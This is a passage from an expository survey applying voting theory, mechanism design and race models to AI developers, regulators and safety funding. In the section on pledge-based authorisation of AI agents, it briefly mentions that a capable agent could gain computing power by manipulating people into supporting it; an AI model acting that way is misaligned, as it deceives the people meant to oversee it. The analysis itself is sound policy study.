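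*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that this problem is normal when policies vary along several dimensions. A series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that is worse for everyone. McKelvey assumed only that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions.

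To exploit such a path, though, a chair would need control of the agenda, perhaps over many rounds, and voters who didn't see where it led. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) reviews reasons to expect more moderate results. If voters can make and enforce deals, the outcome stays in a central region whose size depends on the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. The yolk generally shrinks as voters with distinct positions join. More developers can therefore make majority voting more predictable in practice, even though McKelvey's paths still exist.

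A group can also protect itself by requiring more than a simple majority. A policy is stable if no alternative can gather enough votes to replace it. In *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, Greenberg (1979) showed that when policies vary along d dimensions, a voting rule guarantees that a stable policy exists if and only if the required majority exceeds d/(d + 1) of the voters. He assumed a bounded range of policies without gaps, and voters with continuous preferences who like a compromise between two policies at least as much as the worse of the two.

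| Dimensions of dispute | Required share of voters | Votes needed out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | more than 2/3 | 7 |
| 3 | more than 3/4 | 7 |
| 4 | more than 4/5 | 8 |
| 8 | more than 8/9 | 9 |

A related result for a fixed list of policies helps explain the fractions. If nine developers split into three groups of three with the rankings in the first table, every policy loses to another by six votes to three. Requiring seven votes stops the cycle. To prevent cycles among T policies, the required majority must exceed (T − 1)/T of the voters, which is again two-thirds when T is three. *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura’s to Greenberg’s theorems* (Saari, 2014) extends these results and gives a common explanation for them and for why single-peaked preferences avoid cycles.

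The required share of votes depends on the number of dimensions, not the number of voters. With two dimensions, it is more than two-thirds, whether there are nine developers or ninety. Adding a developer that takes sides in existing disputes therefore leaves the share unchanged, but adding one that opens a new dispute may raise it.

However, a stable policy can be a bad one, and when change needs seven votes out of nine, three developers can keep it in place. Greenberg's condition guarantees stability even under the worst possible combination of preferences, and many actual groups would have a stable policy with a smaller majority. A body could also reach a stable policy by voting on one dimension at a time and taking the median on each, but it would have to forbid deals that trade a concession on testing for one on open weights.

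### Copies of proposals and copies of voters

Under some voting rules, submitting several versions of the same proposal can help or hurt its chances. In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for this, called independence of clones. Clones are options that every voter ranks together, with no other option between them. A rule passes if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

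Suppose five of nine developers prefer licensing to disclosure and four prefer disclosure. If each votes for one policy, licensing wins. But if someone submits a second, nearly identical licensing draft, the five may split three to two, and disclosure wins with four votes. The Borda count also fails, but there a near-duplicate helps its own side. If the supporters of disclosure submit a second draft, which everyone ranks just below their first, and a first place earns two points and a second place one, licensing gets 10 points and the original disclosure draft gets 13, although a majority still prefers licensing. Instant-runoff voting passes Tideman's test. It eliminates the draft with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, so the two votes for one licensing draft go to the other, and licensing wins five to four.

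Clone-proof rules don't solve the separate problem of near-identical voters. If every company has one vote, an owner that splits its lab into three companies gets three votes. Giving each owner one vote instead removes that advantage.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give independent companies that share an outlook. On a factual question, ten labs whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent voices, as calculated in the previous section. When the dispute is over what the companies want, a rule would still affect all ten, so giving them less weight might be unfair. But the number of companies may reflect little more than how cheap it is to start one of that kind. A body could require a majority within each paradigm, which would stop the larger paradigm from outvoting the smaller one but would also give each a veto.

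Early nineteenth-century corporations often gave each shareholder one vote however many shares they owned, whereas one vote per share is now the most common rule (Miller, 2021). Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2026) mention expertise and seniority as reasons for giving voters unequal power. Weighting AI developers' votes by computing power or number of users would stop a company from gaining votes by splitting, since each part would carry only its own share of the weight. It would also favour the largest developers. The choice of measure would matter a great deal, since Anthropic, for example, leads on model scores but not on estimated training computation.

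Voting weights can also be a poor guide to power. If three developers hold 49%, 48% and 3% of the votes, any two of them make a majority, so all three are equally powerful. If the largest gains two percentage points, it has 51% and decides every vote alone. Dasgupta and Maskin defend ordinary majority voting with equal weights. Their requirements for a voting rule include equal treatment of voters, independence of irrelevant alternatives and resistance to strategic voting, even by coalitions. Wherever preferences allow any rule to meet all the requirements, majority rule is the only one that does.

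### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, offers a way to choose how many developers should have to agree before a decision binds all of them. The best rule minimises the sum of two costs that each member expects. The cost of being overruled falls as the rule requires more members to consent, and it reaches zero at unanimity, when nobody can impose a decision on anyone else. The cost of reaching a decision rises as more members must consent, and the rise is steep near unanimity.

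The following numbers for a group of nine are invented.

| Votes required | Cost of deciding | Cost of being overruled | Total | Total if being overruled costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | **8** | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 10 | **14** |
| 9 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The fourth column might fit a decision about the format of a safety report, and the fifth might fit a ban on open weights, since a ban could force a company to close. One body may therefore need different voting rules for different subjects. Buchanan and Tullock treat a simple majority as one possible rule among many, with no special status. They also compare the total cost of deciding collectively with the cost of leaving everyone free to act. If leaving everyone free has a cost of 7 in the fourth column, the group does better not to decide collectively.

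Decisions become harder to reach as the rule approaches unanimity because every member can hold out for a larger share of the gains, which is one way that consensus can slow a standards body. A second chapter, Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, separates the size of the group from the number of consents it needs. Getting seven developers to agree is easier in a group of nine than in a group of seven, because the group of nine can do without up to two that demand too much. More developers can therefore make agreement easier if the rule lets the others go ahead without the hold-outs, but each newcomer makes it harder if everyone has to agree.

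Two of the assumptions fit AI developers badly. Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose a voting rule before they know which side they will be on in later disputes, and they accept that their analysis fails where permanent coalitions are predictable. An open-weight developer already knows how it will vote on most questions about weights, so it will favour whichever rule protects its business. Buchanan and Tullock also count only the members' costs. If the members are all developers, unanimity protects each of them from the others but does not protect the public.

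### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compares governments by how easily they can change policy. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, meaning actors whose consent is required, and when their positions are further apart.

An extra veto player doesn't always make a difference, though. Suppose policies lie on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the current policy is at 2, and each player prefers whatever is closest to its own favourite. A developer whose favourite is 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6. One whose favourite is 8 will accept anything above 2. Together they can agree on any policy between 2 and 6. Now give a third developer a veto:

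- If its favourite is 6, it accepts anything between 2 and 10, so the range of possible agreements stays the same.
- If its favourite is 3, it accepts only policies between 2 and 4, which cuts the range in half.
- If its favourite is 1, it rejects anything stricter than the current policy, and no change is possible.

The developer at 6 lies between the existing two, and Tsebelis proves that existing players always "absorb" a newcomer who lies between them. In two dimensions, they also absorb a newcomer inside the shape that their favourite policies form. The players who prefer a proposal to the current policy lie on the same side of a straight line midway between the two policies. If all the existing players are on that side, anyone located among them is too.

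A tenth closed lab with middling views on testing would probably be absorbed in this sense, but an open-weight developer with equally middling views might not be, because it also disagrees with the others about open weights. The result concerns only which policies everyone would accept. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, an absorbed player can still delay a deal by holding out for a favour.

Within the acceptable range, the proposer has an advantage. If the developer at 4 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the one at 8, it proposes 4. If the developer at 8 makes the offer, it can get almost 6. This advantage shrinks as vetoes narrow the range.

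Members can create something close to a veto without a formal one. If a rule requires seven votes out of nine and one developer opposes every proposal, a proposal needs seven of the other eight votes. Absences have the same effect when the rule counts all members rather than only those voting. Tsebelis calculates that if a quarter of a parliament stays away, an absolute majority requires two-thirds of those present.

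Removing vetoes can speed up decisions considerably. After the Single European Act took effect in 1987, European ministers began using qualified majority voting where they had decided by unanimity. Tsebelis links the change to hundreds of new pieces of legislation and the completion of the single market within five years.

He points out that whether this is good depends on the policy already in place. Vetoes that block a new safety rule would also block the repeal of an existing one. When Anthropic weakened its policy on pausing in February 2026, it needed nobody else's consent. A shared commitment with several veto players would have been harder to adopt and to weaken.

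### Voters who aren't developers

The voters discussed so far have all been developers. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to the development of AI systems, and its voters are everyone a system affects, which can include the general public. It excludes the company that controls the system, because that company already decides how the system will work.

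They identify decisions these voters could make at each stage of development and match many of them to known voting problems. Before development starts, voters could choose which tests a system must pass, using methods for electing a committee, and set the pass marks with a median rule. They could vote on the mix of training data, and rule out model architectures that use too much energy or are too hard to explain. For fine-tuning, they could elect a set of written values for the model to follow. Voters would also decide whether the finished system has met its requirements, and make other collective decisions to guide its behaviour in use.

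Bachmann and colleagues are wary of giving every voter equal weight. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps school students choose university courses, and its stakeholders are the education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions that each want prominence. With equal votes, the eight institutions could outvote everyone else. People may also deserve more weight if a system affects them more. The framework leaves the weights open, but Bachmann and colleagues want the public to set them democratically, perhaps through a council advised by experts, so that companies can't use technical arguments to override people's input.

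They also propose ways to measure whether a system takes people's preferences into account. One is to compare its answers with and without their input. If everyone prefers the answer produced without their input, something has gone wrong. Another is to check how often people get a worse result by taking part than by staying away, which can happen under some well-known voting rules.

The framework is conceptual, and Bachmann and colleagues haven't tested it on a real system or specified who the stakeholders would be in a given case. It addresses whether decisions fit the interests of the people they affect, since a vote among developers can easily miss those interests. A new developer would get no vote on its own system, and being a developer wouldn't give it a vote on anyone else's, but it would create another system that other people might vote on.

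## Mechanism design: drawing out private information and sharing costs

Voting rules combine what people want, but they can't reveal a fact that only one developer knows, such as how dangerous its unreleased model is. A regulator that needs this fact usually has to ask the developer, which has a reason to understate the danger because it would prefer lighter rules. Developers that share the cost of safety work also have a reason to mislead, because each can pay less by pretending that the work is worth little to it.

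### What one interested adviser reveals

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only its developer knows the figure. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points less strict (a bias of 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1). Economists call the developer's report to the regulator cheap talk, because the developer can report any figure without penalty and nobody can check it.

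If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 50 would report 40. The regulator would expect this and add 10 points, so the developer would report 30, and so on until the reports meant nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) proved that an adviser with this kind of bias can credibly convey only which of several ranges contains the truth.

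Here there are at most two ranges, 0 to 70 and 70 to 100. The regulator sets strictness at 35 if the developer reports "low" and at 85 if it reports "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model has a risk of exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so it doesn't mind which it reports. Below 70 it prefers to report "low" and above 70 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie.

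A third message would not work. For the developer to be indifferent at every boundary, each range must be longer than the next riskier one by four times the bias, or 40 points. Even if the riskiest range had no length, the other two would need 40 and 80 points, which together exceed the whole scale. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than the length of the scale. A bias of 1 point allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 5 points allows up to three. At 25 points or more, the developer can't tell the regulator anything.

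The two messages reduce the regulator's typical error from about 29 points to 18. The developer also loses from the missing detail. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the version with the most ranges if they chose before the adviser learned the truth.

### When a second adviser helps

Developers can often do better than cheap talk by sharing test results that a regulator can verify. They can then withhold results but not invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that one adviser may be enough if the regulator is shrewd and well informed. If the regulator knows that a developer has run a test, it can assume that silence means the worst possible result. Any developer with a better result then gains by showing it.

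This fails if the regulator doesn't know which tests the developer ran, because a silent developer may have no results to disclose. Competition between advisers can make up for the regulator's ignorance if their interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica put Milgrom and Roberts's condition, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants it known. A closed developer might gladly publish evidence that released weights are dangerous, and an open-weight developer might gladly publish evidence that they are not. But ten closed developers might all keep quiet about a weakness in closed models.

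When nobody can check the advice, the direction of each adviser's bias matters even more. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two advisers who both know the truth and speak publicly, one after the other. In one example, both want to pull the decision the same way, one by 2.5 points on the 0-to-100 scale and the other by about 11. The table converts the paper's results into the decision-maker's typical error.

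| Advice used | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Less biased adviser alone | 9.1 points |
| More biased adviser alone | 18.2 points |
| Both, if neither knows about the other | 9.0 points |
| Both, if each knows about the other | 15.7 points at best |

The second adviser makes things worse because the first can slant its advice, confident that the second will go along with it. The decision-maker does best to listen only to the less biased adviser, and Krishna and Morgan proved that adding an adviser who is biased in the same direction, and at least as strongly, never helps. When all developers want laxer rules, a regulator therefore gains little from consulting more of them, unless a new one is less biased than the rest or has its own evidence.

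An adviser who wants stricter rules is more useful. Suppose a developer wants strictness set 10 points below the true risk, and a second adviser, perhaps a rival that already meets a tougher standard, wants it set 10 points above. The developer names a figure first. The regulator adopts that figure unless the second adviser names one at least 20 points higher, in which case the regulator adopts the second adviser's.

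If the true risk is 50, the rival would like a strictness of 60. When the developer honestly reports 50, the rival gains nothing by objecting, because the lowest figure it can name is 70, which is just as far from 60. If the developer reports 45 instead, the rival can object with 65, which is closer to 60, and the developer ends up with stricter rules than honesty would have brought, so the developer reports honestly.

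The method works up to a risk of 80. Above that, the rival would have to name a figure over 100, and the developer reports 90 for every model, so the regulator can't tell the most dangerous models apart. By symmetry, if the order of speakers is reversed, the regulator can't tell the safest fifth of models apart instead, which it would probably prefer.

Opposed advisers don't help if both are extreme, which in this example means each has a bias of at least 50 points. The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate that allows rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

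Advisers can also help when they are biased on different subjects. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) showed that two advisers can reveal all the unknown facts when those facts have more than one dimension. Lai, Lim and Wang explain that this holds however biased the advisers are, because each specialises in a different part of the advice.

For example, a regulator might need to know how strict the rules should be for testing and for releasing weights, where the right levels are 60 and 30. A closed developer wants testing rules 10 points less strict than that and release rules 10 points stricter. These biases cancel out in the sum of the two levels, so it can honestly report a sum of 90. An open-weight developer wants both rules 10 points less strict, so its biases cancel out in the difference, and it honestly reports a difference of 30. From the sum and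 the difference, the regulator can work out that the levels are 60 and 30.

The two developers can gain by lying together, though neither can gain by lying alone. If the closed developer reports 80 and the open-weight developer reports 20, the regulator sets testing at 50 and leaves the release rules at 30. Both developers wanted lighter testing, so both are better off. The calculation also fails if their biases fall along the same line, and Battaglini's general result requires facts whose values have no upper or lower limits.

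A more serious difficulty is that the advisers in Krishna and Morgan's and Battaglini's theoretical models all know the truth. Rival AI developers know a lot about general questions, such as what safeguards cost or how often customers try to misuse models, and on these questions it matters which kinds of developer a regulator hears from, for instance when drafting the EU code. But if only one developer has tested an unreleased model, a rival can't contradict its claims about that model with any authority, however opposed their interests are. The regulator would learn more if outside evaluators had access to the model than if another ten developers were invited to comment.

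### Attaching consequences to evidence

A regulator can also commit in advance to rules that tie a developer's profits to what it reports or how its model performs. Mechanism designers compare such rules using the revelation principle, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) restates for AI. If any set of rules produces a desired outcome when participants pursue their own interests, then a simpler set produces the same outcome by having each participant report its private information and giving it no reason to lie. So to prove that no rules can achieve a goal, one only has to show that no rules of this simpler kind can.

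Singh and colleagues apply this to a regulator that can test a company's model but can't see inside it. The company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which caps its price according to its test results. The aim is to design licences so that a company with a compliant model can expect a profit, while one with a non-compliant model can't expect to recover the fee and so chooses to stay out.

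They proved that such licences exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is itself non-compliant and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Checklists can easily violate the first condition. Suppose a model must score at least 75% on each of two tasks. One model scores 95% on the first task and 65% on the second, and another scores 65% and 95%, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of them at random scores about 80% on both tasks and passes. If the regulator designs the licences to prevent this, it also shuts out an honest company whose single model scores 80% on both tasks, because the test results look the same.

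These licences work only through incentives, and nothing in the scheme physically stops a company from releasing a model. Singh and colleagues assume that companies respond rationally to expected profits and that one company's result doesn't depend on what other companies do. Under those assumptions, the regulator could apply the scheme to three developers or thirty without changing its effect on any of them.

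### Paying for shared safety work

Some safety work benefits every developer, including those that don't pay for it. Suppose three developers are considering a shared testing laboratory that costs 90. It is worth 55 to A, 40 to B and 15 to C, a total of 110, so they should build it. If each pays according to the value it reports, each has a reason to understate that value. If each pays 30 regardless of what it reports, C would lose 15 and has a reason to exaggerate that loss.

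*Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) quotes the Nobel prize committee as saying that it was a surprise when Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found a way to remove these incentives. Each developer pays an equal share of the cost, plus a charge if its report changes the decision. The charge equals the net loss that the change causes the other developers. Without A, the other two would not build the laboratory, because B would gain 10 after paying its share and C would lose 15. A's report changes that decision and leaves them worse off by 5 in total, so A pays an extra 5. B's and C's reports don't change the decision, so they pay nothing extra.

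Each developer now does best by reporting its true value, whatever the others report. A could avoid the charge only by understating its value so much that nobody builds the laboratory, and it would then lose 20. C could block the project only by paying a charge of 35, more than the 15 it would save. This result assumes that a developer's willingness to pay doesn't depend on its wealth.

The payments come to 95, however, which is 5 more than the laboratory costs. The group can't return the 5 to B and C, because they would then have a reason to change their reports to increase A's charge. C also ends up worse off than it would be without the laboratory, so it would refuse to take part if it could. A second version of the mechanism avoids this loss by charging each developer only the part of the cost that the others' values don't cover.

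| Developer | Value | Payment if participation is compulsory | Gain | Payment if participation is voluntary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 15 | 30 | −15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | 110 | 95 | 15 | 55 | 55 |

Everyone is now willing to join and has no reason to lie, but the payments fall 35 short of the cost, so an outsider has to pay the difference.

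Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even two parties can't generally escape this problem. Suppose one developer owns a set of safety tests and another wants to license it. Only the owner knows what the deal would cost it, only the buyer knows what the license is worth to it, and the value may or may not exceed the cost. No voluntary scheme can then complete every worthwhile deal without money from outside. If both figures are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a deal is worthwhile half the time, but the best possible scheme completes only the deals in which the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time. The problem disappears if everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. For example, if the cost is certainly below 40 and the value certainly above 60, the two developers can agree on a price of 50 without knowing anything more.

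### Why larger groups may fund less

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a group in which everyone must agree to a project and each member's valuation is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows. They gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

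Suppose each developer values a joint safety programme at either 10 or 2, with equal probability, and the programme costs 5 for each developer in the group. The average value is 6, so a large group should almost always go ahead. A developer that values the programme at 2 will pay no more than 2. One that values it at 10 can claim to value it at 2, so it will pay more only to the extent that this lie would make the programme less likely to go ahead. Its report often decides whether the programme goes ahead in a group of three, but almost never in a large group, where nearly every developer therefore offers about 2 and the group can't raise 5 each.

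| Developers | Chance the programme is worthwhile | Highest chance of funding it voluntarily when it is worthwhile and without outside money |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 66% | 42% |
| 11 | 73% | 27% |
| 31 | 93% | 4% |

Both columns give probabilities before anyone knows the valuations. Three developers can fund the programme whenever it is worthwhile, while eleven can do so in slightly more than a third of such cases.

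The cost in this example grows with the group, as it would for audits of every member or a pause that costs each member revenue. But a set of tests might cost 50 however many developers use it. In that case, 25 developers could fund it by paying 2 each, without finding out who values it more. So extra developers make it easier to pay for safety work that everyone can share at no further cost, and harder to pay for work that must be repeated for each developer.

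*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extended the result to groups whose members' information is partly related. It considered rules that treat members alike and work similarly as the group grows. Members who would gain from a change understate their gains, and those who would lose exaggerate their losses. As the group grows, both the decision and the payments stop depending on what individual members report. The group then can't direct compensation to the members who really lose, and if any of them can refuse, nothing changes. The paper cites American oil fields, where dividing a field among separate owners is wasteful. In 1975, more than a century after the first US oil discovery, owners had still not fully combined as many as 60% of Oklahoma's fields and 80% of those in Texas, although they generally agreed that combining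 them was efficient.

Compulsory participation removes the obstacle. A government could charge all 31 developers 5 each and run the programme. Those that value it at 10 would gain 5, those that value it at 2 would lose 3, and the group would gain on average. The government would need to know only that the average value is above 5, which is much easier to find out than each developer's value. But it wouldn't know which developers had lost and should be compensated, and it could be wrong about the average.

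The theorem also has an exception that may matter for AI. If members' valuations depend on a shared unknown, such as how much a new kind of safety research is worth to anyone, a scheme can compare each member's report with the others and penalise those that don't fit. Earlier economists had shown that even a slight correlation between valuations can be enough to make this work, but Lehrer and Neeman doubt that a real organiser would know enough about each member's beliefs. Similarity may make developers poor sources of independent evidence about risk, but it may also make it harder for them to lie about what a shared project is worth to them.

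### Pledges with refunds

Crowdfunding sites use a simpler scheme. Each participant makes a pledge, and the project goes ahead if the pledges reach a target by a deadline. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund. Some treaties similarly take effect only once enough countries have joined.

For the laboratory that costs 90, A could pledge 45, B 33 and C 12. All three would gain, and none could free ride, because if any of them pledged less, the project would fail and it would lose its gain. But if each expects the others to pledge nothing, none can reach the target alone, so pledging nothing is also an equilibrium. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes two refinements that address this. One pays a bonus to those who pledged to a project that failed, and the other makes the bonus larger for those who pledged early. Mailath and Postlewaite's result still applies to both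 when valuations are private and independent. A developer that doesn't know the others' values can't tell whether its full pledge is necessary, so it has a reason to hold some back.

The paper, dated August 2026, proposes using such pledges to decide whether an AI agent may keep operating. People affected by the agent contribute a special currency, either to authorise it or to halt it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. For example, if five supporters contribute 4 each, their support is (5 × 2)² = 100. If one opponent contributes 36, the opposing support is only 36, so the supporters win even though they contributed just 20 in total.

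The agent may run if support for it reaches a minimum level and exceeds opposition by a set margin. It then gets a limited computing budget for a fixed period, after which people contribute again. If the agent isn't approved, contributors get their money back with a bonus for contributing early. A separate safety limit applies however much support the agent has. The company that runs the agent also posts a bond, which goes to anyone an investigation finds the agent has harmed.

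Chandra and colleagues proved that people whom the agent harms have no reason to support it, and that people who benefit have no reason to oppose it as long as their contribution plus any possible bonus doesn't exceed what the agent is worth to them. The main theorem shows that the agent gets permission exactly when the support people are willing to give, weighted in this way, passes the minimum and the margin. The theorem assumes that everyone knows everyone else's valuation, so it avoids the problem of private information that makes funding hard in large groups. It also excludes equilibria in which people fail to coordinate.

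The proposal largely assumes enforcement. The computing budget is a signed licence that chips are supposed to check, and it binds an agent only if the agent's chips check it and a trustworthy body holds the signing key. Hardware can record which model ran and how much computation it used, but a person or court still has to decide whether the model caused harm. Companies would join voluntarily only if the law exposed them to heavy liability for operating outside the scheme. The organisers must also verify that every contributor is a different person. If the opponent in the example could split its 36 among nine false identities, its support would rise from 36 to 324.

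The scheme suits agents whose effects are reversible and fall on a clearly defined group of people, such as an agent that allocates electricity on a local grid. Chandra and colleagues exclude general-purpose chatbots and anything that could cause catastrophic harm, so the scheme would not settle a dispute among frontier developers. They also leave open a problem that ordinary crowdfunding doesn't have. A capable agent could gain computing power by manipulating people into supporting it.

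## Race models: how the number of rivals affects safety

Developers that haven't joined a pledge, licensing scheme or shared laboratory still decide how careful to be while watching each other. Economists model this decision as a race. In most race models, adding rivals makes every developer less careful. The exceptions depend on what rivals know about each other, how similar their technology is and whether they publish their findings.

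### Skill against caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that several later papers start from. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

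A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, which may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first is worth little or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

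Assume that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

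s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it loses little by cutting safety. Safety therefore falls as n grows.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 0.5. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when µ = 1, but for only a fifth of that gap when µ = 5.

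| Teams | µ = 1, nobody knows any capability | µ = 1, each knows its own | µ = 1, each knows all | µ = 5, nobody knows any capability | µ = 5, each knows its own | µ = 5, each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| 20 | 90% | 91% | 90% | 50% | 55% | 58% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. In one case, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1%. Strong teams in this case expect to win and take full precautions, so disaster happens only if a weak team wins, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With ten teams the benefit disappears, because even the strongest team fears losing enough to take fewer precautions.

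When every team's capability is public, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two teams. If the leader sets its safety at s, the second team can win by setting its own safety Δ lower, which is worth s − Δ to it, or let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. A newcomer weaker than the top two doesn't change the gap and so adds no risk. By this logic, another lab as capable as Anthropic would be more dangerous than another open-weight lab three months behind.

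### What rivals know about each other

That conclusion relies on the extreme assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because a state then gains more by cutting corners on safety.

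Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same only for very decisive races, where luck matters little. Public knowledge leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they are close. When luck matters more, the first effect outweighs the second. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6. States that don't know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

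Their historical examples illustrate both effects but don't test the model. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and Eisenhower, who had been in no hurry, made the American satellite programme a priority. Secrecy made the missile race worse. The United States built intercontinental missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind, but in 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Hidden capabilities may also make restraint harder for AI developers to sustain, as Fudenberg and Koh found in a model that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises.

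In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's system can also cause harm, whereas Armstrong and colleagues counted only harm from the winner's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both systems matter equally, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's system mattered, provided that amount was below full safety. Several AI developers now have powerful systems in use at once, so this model probably fits them better than one in which only the winner's system can cause harm.

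### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides scarce resources, such as people and chips, between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. In the model, when the same pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Total speed therefore rises, and so does the chance that AGI brings doom when it arrives.

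They also identified a critical number of firms above which AGI's expected value for each firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms race because one that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A simpler model with invented numbers reproduces this pattern. Each firm's chance of reaching AGI in any month is proportional to the resources it spends on speed. If it gets there first, the chance of doom equals the share of its resources it spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom is worth −0.5 to every firm, and firms care less about later payoffs than earlier ones. The middle columns show the chance of doom once AGI arrives.

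| Firms | Fixed pool divided among them | Few resources per firm | Twenty times as many per firm | Expected value of the race to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 31% | 18% | positive |
| 2 | 27% | 32% | 27% | positive |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 33% | zero |
| 8 | 36% | 35% | 37% | negative |

With eight well-resourced firms, each can expect to lose 0.10 by racing, but it would lose 0.18 by staying out while the other seven raced. The critical number of firms in this example is 2 + 1/D, where D is a firm's loss from doom divided by the value of the prize. That number is four when the loss is half the prize's value and three when the two are equal. Nobody knows D for real companies, whose managers may also care about more than the company's losses.

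In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the chance of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. The example suggests why. With one or two firms, AGI is worth having, and impatience pushes firms towards speed. Better-resourced firms will reach AGI soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can put more into safety. With eight firms, AGI is bad for them on average, so they limit their speed to delay it. When resources are plentiful, one firm's restraint delays AGI very little, so each firm puts more into speed. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the chance of doom in an industry with few firms and lower it in one with many.

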